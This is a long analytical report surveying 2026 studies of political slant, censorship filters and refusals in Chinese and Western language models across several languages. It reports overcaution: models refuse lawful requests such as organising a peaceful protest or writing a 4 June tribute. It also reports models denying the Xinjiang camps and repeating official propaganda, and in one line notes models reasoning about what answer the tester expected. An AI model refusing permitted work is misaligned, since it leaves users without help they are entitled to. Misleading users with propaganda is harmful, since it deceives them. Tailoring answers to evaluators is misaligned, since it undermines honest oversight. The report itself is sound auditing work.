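Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested much newer systems for the evaluation company Vals AI. The comparison of languages includes ten models from China (among them DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3), eleven from the United States (among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5), and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. They answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Each model received an average score between −1 (least pro-China) and +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers counting as zero.

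Most of the models, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The Russian and Spanish results show that Chinese is the unusual one of the four languages, which a comparison with English alone couldn't have shown.

The differences in average score between languages were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones, even though Chinese prompts raised the odds of slant about equally in both groups. An average score behaves more like a percentage than like odds, so the same increase in odds raises the score more for a model that is already fairly favourable to China than for one that seldom is.

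Ozerov also found that most recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions, though DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions. Chinese models do not always follow the Party, however. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and more of the models reasoned about which response the tester expected. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically made them less favourable to China, so a gap measured in chat may not apply to the same model in another product.

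Narrower tests show that the difference can be large on a single subject. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models about the sovereignty of Taiwan and found that 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and in English. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese answers and in none of its French and English answers, though there were only ten of those. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. In Chinese, the newer Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June, sometimes citing Chinese law.

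China's rules don't require Mistral, a French company, to favour the official position in answers to users in Europe. One possible explanation for its models' Chinese answers is that they learned from text written by Chinese models, but this is a guess. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German AI company Aleph Alpha suspects this happened with Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. That model repeated the Party line in 17% of its answers to Aleph Alpha's questions. About 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in its later training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models.

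### Favouring China or just sounding positive

A favourable answer about China in Chinese is weak evidence of political slant if the model writes more warmly about everything in Chinese. Lim and Röttger's study makes it possible to check for this because it includes American subjects as well as Chinese ones. They drew 60 issues from more than 13,000 news articles, half from American media and half from Chinese media. They placed each issue in 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. With three wordings of each issue and two languages, they had 36,000 prompts per model.

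A judge model labelled each text as favourable, neutral or critical towards its issue, or as a refusal. The table combines the "only" and "mostly" labels within the favourable and critical categories and shows the change from English to Chinese.

| Model | Favourable, China issues | Critical, China issues | Favourable, US issues | Critical, US issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% → 31.3% | 33.4% → 17.9% | 22.1% → 27.1% | 10.5% → 8.1% |
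| Llama-3.3 | 11.9% → 22.0% | 39.7% → 32.6% | 20.9% → 24.3% | 17.8% → 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% → 38.0% | 34.1% → 14.8% | 13.7% → 16.6% | 19.2% → 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% → 39.0% | 27.1% → 10.8% | 13.2% → 14.3% | 19.0% → 30.4% |

The two American models also became slightly more favourable on US issues, so part of their shift may come from a tendency to answer more favourably in Chinese whatever the topic. That tendency can't explain most of the shift, since GPT-4o-mini gained 20 points on China issues and only 5 on US ones. It also wouldn't explain why DeepSeek and Qwen became much more critical on US issues in Chinese.

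However, the two sets of issues are not fully separate. The US set came from Chinese news and includes China's panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia. A positive text on either counts as favourable on a US issue, even though it may simply favour China.

Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with that of the model's origin. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of labels have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become less alike. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered most on Chinese subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, on which GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Origin mattered more than language on several American subjects, including economic policy and US influence in Latin America.

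Yang and colleagues likewise found a slightly larger gap between languages (10.1 points) than between Chinese and other models (8.9 points). But Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered far more than language for refusals. The three teams tested different models on different tasks, but their results suggest that a model's maker largely determines how often it refuses, while its slant depends at least as much on the language of the question as on the maker.

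### Whether models take language as a clue about the user

Ozerov suggests that a model may use the language of a question to infer how it should respond. It would answer a question in English from the viewpoint of the English-speaking world, and a question in Simplified Chinese from the viewpoint of mainland China. Ozerov cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that language models internally represent a user's traits, such as gender and education, and that altering these representations substantially changed the models' answers.

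Ozerov added a system prompt saying that the model was running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Telling models that they were in the United States generally made them less favourable to China. Some models were more favourable to China when the prompt placed the company in mainland China rather than the United States.

Models can therefore use information about their setting, as the hypothesis requires, but this doesn't show that they treat language as a clue to that setting. If they do, naming the country should make language matter much less, because the model no longer has to infer the country from it. A model told that it works at an American company should then give roughly the same answer to a question in Chinese as in English. A large remaining gap would suggest other causes, such as the Chinese text in the model's training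 data or Chinese examples used in post-training. The system prompt is also ambiguous, since a model told that it works in mainland China might infer that Chinese law applies, whatever the user believes.

On open questions, Ozerov found only a slight difference between Traditional and Simplified Chinese in how much the answers favoured Beijing. The difference was much larger on multiple-choice questions. If models adjusted strongly to the user's likely location, answers in Traditional characters would be far less favourable to Beijing on both kinds of question, because those characters suggest a user in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Perhaps models respond to location when they have to pick an option and rely more on familiar Chinese phrasing when they write freely.

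A developer can use the deployment result without knowing what causes it. A sentence in the system prompt is easy to add and seems to reduce slant in at least some models. An operator could also use this against users by naming mainland China instead to get more favourable answers.

### When a small gap means conformity in both languages

*Model Audit* is a web audit by Waight and colleagues, whose six studies in Nature examined how state media in training data affects models. It covers nine commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each received 828 questions about leaders, governments and institutions in six countries, in English and in Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate on the answers so that each pair could be compared in the same language. Six judge models then decided which answer "reflects more positively" on the subject,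 and the order of the answers varied to avoid biasing them.

A score of 0.5 means the Chinese and English answers won equally often, and a score of 1 means the Chinese answer always won. All nine models described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Two of them were Claude models, although Anthropic has reported a score of 94% for Claude on the company's own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026).

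DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 0.59 on China looks close to balance because its English answers already favoured Beijing strongly, leaving little room for its Chinese answers to be more favourable. In English, it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". In a separate comparison between models, *Model Audit* ranks V4 Pro as the most pro-China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Multiplying the odds by 40 would raise a probability of 50% to nearly 98%.

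V4 Pro therefore comes close to uniform conformity, giving the official account in both languages. It is consistent across languages but would do badly on any test of even-handedness. Another model could also score 0.59 by giving factual answers in both languages, with slightly more favourable wording in Chinese. Distinguishing the two models requires measuring how favourable the answers are in each language.

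The score is also limited because it measures how often the Chinese answer is more favourable than the English one, but not by how much. A model could score close to 1 even if every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable than its English counterpart. If half the Chinese answers were far more favourable and half far less, the model would score 0.5, even though its answers would be very inconsistent across the two languages.

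V4 Pro's score also leaves out the 22.5% of questions it refused in one or both languages, which were probably the more sensitive ones. Jarvis AI reports that the model refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's 967 questions about subjects sensitive in China.

Aleph Alpha's judge rated only 17% to 41% of the answers from six Chinese models as balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in this contrast because it sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to Chinese products. Jarvis AI gives one score per model with no breakdown by language, although Mendès France's results for Mistral Medium show that a model's answers can differ greatly between languages.

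Two other tests of Chinese chatbots also found extensive slant in English. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time across English and Mandarin prompts, and readily repeated the claims in both languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and concludes that changing the language "does not help bypass censorship". These findings are compatible with higher odds of slant in Chinese, since a user who switches to English may improve the chances of a frank answer but still be unlikely to get one.

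### How far to trust the judges

People often disagree about whether an answer is slanted. Pairs of human experts in Yang and colleagues' study agreed on whether the model had refused for 97% of answers, but on whether it had favoured the official account for only 65%. A model judge can hardly be more reliable than the human labels it is measured against.

Missed cases create a false gap between languages only if the judge misses a larger share of slanted answers in one language than in the other. A judge that caught 60% of slanted answers in Chinese and 30% in English would report twice as much slant in Chinese even if the true rates were equal. If Opus caught 44% in both languages, as it did in the human sample, the true rates would be about 36% in Chinese and 13% in English. The odds ratio would then be about 3.7, higher than the 3.1 from Opus's unadjusted labels.

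Opus did have this kind of imbalance between groups of models. In the human sample, it missed all six slanted answers from the non-Chinese models but only 17 of 35 from the Chinese models, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The Chinese models slanted 3.2 times as often as the others by Opus's labels, but 1.6 times as often by both GPT-5.5's labels and the human majority.

Lim and Röttger checked whether judge models were equally accurate in both languages. They had people label 250 English and 250 Chinese texts, tested six candidate judges against those labels and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels, it scored 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so their language gap is unlikely to come from a judge that is much more accurate in one language. The web audit uses translation to guard against the same problem,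 although Google Translate may change the tone of an answer. Some of the web audit's judges also scored their own answers, but this matters less than usual because both answers in a pair come from the same model.

The judge's instructions affect the results as much as the choice of judge. The judge's prompt in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* lists "CCP/Chinese-biased ideals", refusals and omissions as forms that bias may take, which gives the judge less reason to notice an answer that is unfair to China. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a true but flattering statement can raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues gave their judges a list of expected facts for each subject, and did not count an answer that was faithful to those facts as slanted merely because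 it agreed with Beijing.

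## Filters that sit outside the model

When Radio Free Asia asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in Chinese, an answer appeared and then disappeared moments later. A model can't erase words that have already reached the screen, so a separate filter must have removed them. Such filters matter for consistency across languages because they have their own word lists and training data. Even a model that gave the same answer in every language could appear inconsistent if its filter worked better in some languages than in others.

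### From the prompt to a withdrawn answer

A chat service usually checks the prompt first. If the input filter finds something banned, the service returns an error or a stock sentence, and the model never processes the question. If the prompt passes, the service may search the web, and a filter can stop the exchange before or after the results arrive. The model then writes its answer a few characters or words at a time, and the server streams these pieces to the user's browser while an output filter checks the growing text. If the 200th word triggers the filter, the user has already seen the first 199, so the server sends an error signal and the page replaces the answer with a notice.

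A service could avoid such withdrawals by holding each answer until the filter has checked all of it, but users would wait longer.

The simplest filter compares the text with a list of keywords. Many Chinese speakers call the killings of 4 June 1989 六四, "six-four". A list with only those two characters will not catch "Tiananmen massacre" in English, so the developer has to add entries for each language. The same entry can also block unrelated text, because it matches any number written in Chinese characters in which a four follows a six. If the developer adds the digits 64 as well, the filter will block English questions about 64-bit processors. Chinese words keep the same form, but Uyghur and Mongolian add strings of suffixes to a stem. In those languages, matching whole words will miss many forms of a name, and matching the bare stem may catch unrelated words.

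A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to break the rules. The service blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 answers break the rules, and that in Chinese the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten banned answers and block about ten harmless ones. In a language that was rare in its training data, it might catch only 60% and wrongly flag 5%. It would catch only six banned answers and block about 50 harmless ones. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

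### Five Chinese services in three languages

The most detailed evidence on these filters comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they used an automated browser to put the questions to five services with web search switched on: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. The browser asked each question five times in each language, always in a new chat, for a total of 6,000 exchanges.

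The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the servers, and compared what each server sent with what the page displayed. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, for example, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning. The page alone could also be misleading, because DeepSeek's input blocks came without warning and looked like a refusal by the model, and Doubao sometimes broke off an answer with a stock apology that looked like part of the text.

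All five services blocked some exchanges at the input stage and others at the output stage. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some after the search results had arrived, and Baidu-Chat blocked a few before it had sent any results. Doubao and Qwen blocked mostly at the input stage, while Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek blocked mostly at the output stage. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five runs.

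| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 (74%) | 61 (76%) | 66 (83%) |
| Kimi | 37 (46%) | 39 (49%) | 41 (51%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 (35%) | 30 (38%) | 30 (38%) |
| Qwen | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 22 (28%) |
| Doubao | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) | 6 (8%) |

Every service blocked the fewest questions in English, but the differences were mostly small. Across the five services, 36% of questions were blocked in English, 40% in Simplified Chinese and 41% in Traditional Chinese. Blocking varied far more between services than between languages. Baidu-Chat blocked at least ten times as many questions as Doubao in each language.

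Despite these similar totals, at the input stage Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. In both Chinese scripts, all the services except Baidu-Chat blocked questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and about "May 35th", a coded name for 4 June. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, which it usually answered in full in Chinese.

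The companies probably keep separate lists or classifiers for Chinese and English, and convert one Chinese script into the other before checking a prompt, which is much easier than translating it. This would explain the pattern, but the filters run on the companies' servers, where the researchers could not inspect them. It is less clear why Qwen would be stricter about sovereignty in English. Perhaps Alibaba trusted the model to give the official position in Chinese but not in English. That would fit the greater slant that other researchers have found in Chinese answers, but Ablove and colleagues did not test this explanation.

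Input blocks were also much more consistent than output blocks. Qwen's 165 input blocks came from 33 prompts, each blocked in all five runs. Of the 349 cases in which a service's output filter blocked its answer to a prompt, only 29 recurred in every run. An output filter could apply its rules consistently and still produce this pattern, because the model words its answer differently each time, and a banned name may appear in one version and not in the next.

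The number of answers an output filter blocks in a language is poor evidence of how well it covers that language. Suppose a model names a purged official in English but uses only vague government phrases in Chinese. A filter that works perfectly in both languages will then block more answers in English, although the difference comes from the model.

Web search also affects filtering, because the pages a service retrieves can supply banned material. Kimi found about 30 links per question in English, 27 in Simplified Chinese and 24 in Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 exchanges in which its search results included Wikipedia, which the Great Firewall blocks. Qwen blocked 34 of 373 such exchanges. The two services did not search on the same questions, so these figures don't show that one filter was stricter about Wikipedia than the other.

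All five companies have since changed their services, so the percentages describe March 2025.

### A Spanish answer that vanished

A small test on the night of 17 November 2026 suggests that withdrawals still happen, and in a language that the NDSS study did not cover. AIthropology Lab, a site that publishes essays on AI, asked nine models six questions about feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese (*The answers that disappear*, 2026). Four of the models were Chinese. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then disappeared.

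One of the disappearances followed a Spanish question to DeepSeek about whether Chinese social media sites such as Weibo remove feminist accounts and posts. The model's reasoning, which DeepSeek's interface displays before the answer, included a call for "factual and balanced information". The search found 29 results, and the model opened five pages and began to summarise them, noting that the Cyberspace Administration listed the promotion of "extreme feminism" as a target of its clean-up campaigns. A few moments later, all of this text disappeared, and a one-line refusal suggested talking about something else.

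The information was accurate. AIthropology Lab traced it to a campaign the regulator launched in January 2025, so the service had withdrawn a description of the regulator's own stated policy. A keyword filter could easily make this mistake, because the same phrase may appear in both a banned complaint and an official notice.

DeepSeek's filtering affected this conversation even though the question was in Spanish, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek has a Spanish word list. Two of the pages were Chinese reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and if the model copied a Chinese phrase from them, a Chinese list could have caught it. One night's test also can't show how often this happens, especially since output blocks varied so much from run to run in the larger study.

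### German, Zulu and what counts as moderation

A second study at the same NDSS conference, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, covered many more languages but is weaker evidence about politics. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages, using prompts drawn from 1,118 statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and miscellaneous dangerous subjects. They sent the prompts for commercial models through connections in up to 12 countries.

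"Hard moderation" covers refusals and error messages, while "soft moderation" includes evasion, heavy disclaimers, omissions and misinformation, so it combines deflection with some kinds of slant. German prompts received soft moderation 14.3% of the time and Zulu prompts 24.9%. But German also had the highest rate of hard moderation, 13.3% against about 9% for Zulu, so the total rates were closer, at 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu. Portuguese had the lowest total, at 22.4%.

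These rates combine all five categories of prompts. On average, models moderated 70% of the miscellaneous prompts and 53% of the hate speech, but only 17% of the political prompts. The gap between German and Zulu could come mostly from questions about bombs or sex, and the totals by language don't show whether it exists for political prompts.

The definition of soft moderation is also very broad. When a prompt called gay people a burden on society, Gemini disagreed and said that everyone deserves respect. Lipphardt and colleagues count this as moderation because the model declined to go along with the user. By the same logic, correcting a false political claim could count as moderation.

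Measurement error may account for part of the gap. The researchers used Google Translate for the Zulu prompts, though they had native speakers check the translations. They trained their own classifier to detect soft moderation, and it flagged 54% of all replies, while the two commercial models they used for the same task flagged about 16% and 17%. A manual check supported the classifier in 91% of cases, but they don't break that figure down by language. The example prompts they give from its training data are in English. If the classifier handles Zulu poorly, it could produce some of the difference it was meant to measure.

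The researchers speculate that models have seen little Zulu text and therefore respond to it cautiously. They also speculate that some fragments of a harmless Zulu word might resemble a banned term, since Zulu builds long words from many parts and models process text in fragments. Because the researchers tested the commercial models only through APIs, their results provide little evidence about filters in chat apps.

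### Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian

Among the languages spoken in China, there is least evidence for those where mistakes could matter most politically. Neither NDSS study tested Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian, and Noels and colleagues covered only the official languages of the United Nations. There seems to be no published evidence on how a Chinese chatbot answers a question about the Dalai Lama in Tibetan, or about the Xinjiang camps in Uyghur. There is also no public measure of how many banned or harmless answers the filters catch in these languages.

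The available evidence suggests that coverage of minority languages is weak. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that the models they tested would still write hate speech in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. China has prohibited online content that incites ethnic hatred since 2017, so the gap is in enforcement. However, a model that writes hate speech in Mongolian may still give the official account of Mongolian history, so the finding doesn't show how closely its political answers follow the official line.

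State researchers are building tools for these languages, mainly to monitor what people post. The Turkistan Times, citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that a national laboratory is developing language models for Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian. The laboratory wants to use them for analysing public opinion and for online security, and claims to have built large databases in more than ten minority languages. Chatbot classifiers need similar data, but Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the state's progress is not reaching the commercial models people use.

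The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 1 July 2026, increases the pressure on companies. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, compares the final text with its two drafts. Article 31 bans anyone from making or spreading information that undermines ethnic unity, including ethnic hatred and discrimination. Network operators that find such material among their users' posts must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it, keep records and report it to the authorities. The first draft required them only to take unspecified "measures", keep records and report it. Article 19 also requires network service providers to publicise the state's idea of a single Chinese national community.

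Article 31 makes no exception for any language, so an operator is as responsible for a Uyghur post as for a Mandarin one. It is less clear how the article applies to chatbots. The duty to remove and report concerns information that users publish, and an answer in a private chat may not count as that. The article mentions AI only as a tool for exchanges between ethnic groups. But the general ban on making such information could cover a chatbot's answers, and the Interim Measures already ban much the same content from AI services.

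Article 15 commits the state to supporting the standardisation and digitisation of minority languages, which could eventually supply text for training models and filters. It also promotes Mandarin as the basic language of teaching. A summary in Language Log's *Language policy at the Chinese National People's Congress (NPC)* argues that the aim is to save minority languages from being forgotten, not to support their everyday use. If so, companies may see little commercial reason to build good chatbots or filters for them.

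The 2025 national standard may also leave a gap, because its test banks need to cover only the languages a service supports. A model can often produce some text in unsupported languages, and a company that doesn't count Tibetan as supported could argue that it needn't test in Tibetan.

### Filters compared with training

A provider can add an official's name to a filter within minutes of their fall from favour, while retraining takes longer and may change other answers. But a quick update can make answers inconsistent across languages, because a name added only to the Chinese list is not blocked in other languages until somebody adds it to their lists too.

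Input filters were also more dependable than training in the tests from March 2025. Ablove and colleagues found that the models' own refusals appeared in only about three of five runs on average. Slant was inconsistent too. When they asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, one answer called it a normal rotation of officials and the other four cited reports of an extramarital affair. They conclude that training alone was not reliable enough to satisfy the regulator. That may be less true of newer models, since slant became much more common in later generations of Qwen.

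But a filter can only block answers. It can stop a service from discussing 4 June in Chinese, English and Spanish, but it can't make the model give the same account in all three. A developer who wants either the official account or an even-handed one has to change what the model writes. Heavy filtering also makes it harder to stay under the standard's cap on refusals of permitted political questions, since services blocked answers about who leads the country.

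A company's filter also doesn't apply when people run the model's published weights on their own computers. Lipphardt and colleagues compared the two situations by running DeepSeek V3 locally and through the company's API. In their results section, they report a soft moderation rate of 26.8% through the API and 23.2% locally, but they state the opposite in their abstract. On statements about religion in China, the overall moderation rate was 41% through the API and about 24% locally. However, refusals and errors were slightly less common through the API, at 3.5% compared with 4% locally. A filter that blocked answers should have made them more common, so a hidden system prompt or different settings may better explain the extra evasion.

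Anyone who adapts an open-weight model for Tibetan or Uyghur speakers will have to build a new filter and have few labelled examples to train it on.

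## The same request set in China and elsewhere

A model that refuses a question in Chinese about China may be reacting either to the language or to the country or government the question is about. To find out which, an auditor has to ask about China and about other countries, each in Chinese and in another language. The developer then knows whether to fix how the model handles Chinese or how it handles questions about China in any language.

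The effect of the prompt language can also depend on which country the question is about. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made models choose between countries in paired scenarios, with 28 country pairs and with prompts in English, French and Chinese. Mistral's model favoured France only when the prompts were in French. Detecting this preference required both French prompts and scenarios that included France.

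Many studies vary only the language of the prompt or only the country it concerns. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared languages but asked only about Russia. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, varied the country by having a DeepSeek model rewrite prompts that are sensitive in China for settings such as France, Russia and the United States. The seven models they tested refused most often when the setting was China or Russia and least often when it was the United States or France, yet Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusals do not differ across countries. Their prompts can't settle whether the country affects refusals, because a question about Tibetan independence has no exact French counterpart, and the versions may also differ in how provocative they are.

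### Changing only the place and the government

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the names of two cities and the government. One request is for help organising a peaceful, lawful protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao against the Chinese government's rules on protest zones. A second version replaces these with Lisbon, Porto and the Portuguese government. A third uses invented places, which shows whether a model reacts to China or to any place name.

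The requests also vary by type of activity and political direction. Half ask for help organising other people, through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting, and half ask for help with a solo task, such as writing an opinion piece. Within each half, equal numbers of requests support and oppose the government's policy. The 18 topics, three settings, two kinds of activity and two political directions give 216 requests. Another 12 concern apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive.

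The distinction between organising and opinion comes from research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together to act. If AI developers have adopted the same priorities, their models should be less likely to help with organising, even when it supports the government.

The researchers sent the English requests to ten models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two were small open-weight models, one from each country. They then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models.

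### What Chinese models refuse in English

The table gives refusal rates for the English requests. The last two columns cover the same requests as the first three, grouped by activity instead of setting.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
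| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in Canada. When the request was set in Chinese cities, it gave no plan and pointed the user to official channels.

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap between China and a foreign democracy, because the same models received almost the same words. However, the version set in China changes both where the activity takes place and which government it concerns. None of the requests concerned a rally in Toronto about Beijing's policies, so the experiment can't show whether the models avoid helping with protests against the Chinese government anywhere or avoid helping activists inside China.

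On average, asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15.0. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for a government, but 41.7% of requests to write against one.

For the apolitical activities, organising added only 8 points. The extra effect in political requests is statistically significant if the topics are treated as the sample, but not in a stricter test that accounts for having only four models (p = 0.26). Tone may also contribute, since the protest requests mention shouting slogans, while the requests for opinion pieces promise to answer opposing arguments fairly.

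When the subject is China, the distinction between solo writing and organising matters less than the averages suggest. Even if the Chinese models refused every request to organise there, they must have refused at least 72% of the requests for solo writing about China to reach an overall rate of 86.1%. Given the averages, they refused at most 13% of solo writing requests and at least 39% of organising requests in the other two settings. Liu and colleagues expected the distinction to be sharpest for China, since only organising there threatens the Party. In English, it was at least about as sharp in the other settings.

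The four models also differ from one another. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign democracies, but it was no more likely to refuse organising requests than opinion requests. The other three refused organising requests more often than opinion requests, Doubao by 49 percentage points, Qwen by 42 and Kimi by 19. Doubao also refused 61.1% of requests about foreign democracies, which accounts for much of the four-model average of 24.0%.

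Comparing developers was less informative. In a separate test, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. Randomly shuffling the models' nationalities produced a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

### The same requests in Chinese

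When the experiment was repeated in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points compared with 27.1 in English. But the gap between China and a foreign democracy was 42.4 points smaller, falling from 62 points to roughly 20.

About 23% of answers to the political requests in Chinese were neither full help nor refusals, compared with about 2% in English. Liu and colleagues call these answers deflections, but they count a bare referral to official channels as a refusal. The 23% are therefore hedged answers that give part of the requested help, and some would not count as deflections in the sense used here.

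When the researchers counted these partial answers as non-compliance, the China gap in Chinese rose from 18.4 to 32.3 points, while the English gap stayed the same. Partial answers therefore account for about 14 points of the 42-point drop, or a third. The rest must be because, in Chinese, the models refused requests about China less often, requests about other countries more often, or both.

If a model treats a prompt in Chinese as a sign that the user is in China, as Ozerov suggests, it may become more cautious about protests anywhere. But Chinese developers may also have trained their models more carefully on domestic politics in Chinese than in English, so that the models can give a limited answer in Chinese where they would refuse in English. Developers have a reason to do this because China limits how often models may refuse permitted questions.

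The models' reluctance to help people organise seems to carry over between languages, but their special treatment of China is weaker in Chinese and less often takes the form of a refusal. An English-only audit would therefore overstate how sharply they distinguish China from other countries when they answer in Chinese.

The size of the change in form is uncertain. Two AI reviewers labelled the English responses and agreed 96.6% of the time on whether the model had refused. A third, partly automated step settled their disagreements, and human coders confirmed a large China gap in a sample of 480 responses. But the reviewers rarely agreed on what counted as partial help. One applied that label to 30 of 3,436 English responses and the other to 383, with only five in common. The preliminary Chinese labels have not gone through the third step, so the figure of 23% could change considerably.

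### Models that recognise what they refuse

A model might refuse to help with an opinion piece because it mistakes the request for a call to protest. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify each one. They used two versions of the question, asking about the request's potential for collective action in one and whether it was about organising people in the other.

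DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly identified 95.2% of the political opinion requests as not involving organising, and 99.8% of the organising requests as involving it. They made no mistakes on the apolitical activities. The test was fairly easy because the organising requests explicitly mention recruiting people, but the opinion requests that the models had refused were just as clear.

Doubao refused to classify requests about political organising in China 61 of 72 times, but refused only once across all the other political requests. It classified every apolitical request, including those about organising events in China. Its restriction seems to cover any discussion of a request about political organising in China, so the test can't show whether it recognises the distinction.

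The researchers also report that the other three models refused 20.6% of the requests that the models themselves had labelled as mere opinion, although this figure pairs Chinese labels with English refusals. It is probably too low, because Kimi's share is given as 7.9%, but its refusal rate for requests about China implies at least about 13%.

An inability to tell the two kinds of request apart is therefore a poor explanation for these three models' broad refusals. Liu and colleagues consider three other explanations. Developers may have made the models refuse too much because they would face worse consequences for letting banned content through, safety training on other harms may have affected political requests too, or the training data may be responsible. Their experiment shows that naming China changes how the models respond, but it can't separate these causes or show that Chinese regulation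 led to this behavior.

### American models and other countries' speech laws

American models also refused more often when the request named China. Their refusal rates in the table correspond to 67 refusals, of which 66 were for requests about China and 65 were for requests to organise. They refused about 45% of requests to organise in China, including about two thirds of those against the government and about a quarter of those supporting it. They refused almost none of the opinion requests. In English, then, the American models distinguished between organising and opinion requests about China more clearly than the Chinese models did.

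The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers more countries, in two groups. The restrictive group, whose governments punish criticism, includes Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The permissive group includes Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In March 2026, the Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek with seven prompts and collected 13,524 responses. Two of the prompts asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a leader, office, institution or government. On those two prompts, the overall refusal rate was 34% for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive group.

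The Board used only English so that differences in the models' fluency would not distort the comparison between countries. The results show that it matters which country a request is about, but not whether a request about Thailand's king would fare better or worse in Thai than in English.

| Model | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
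| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

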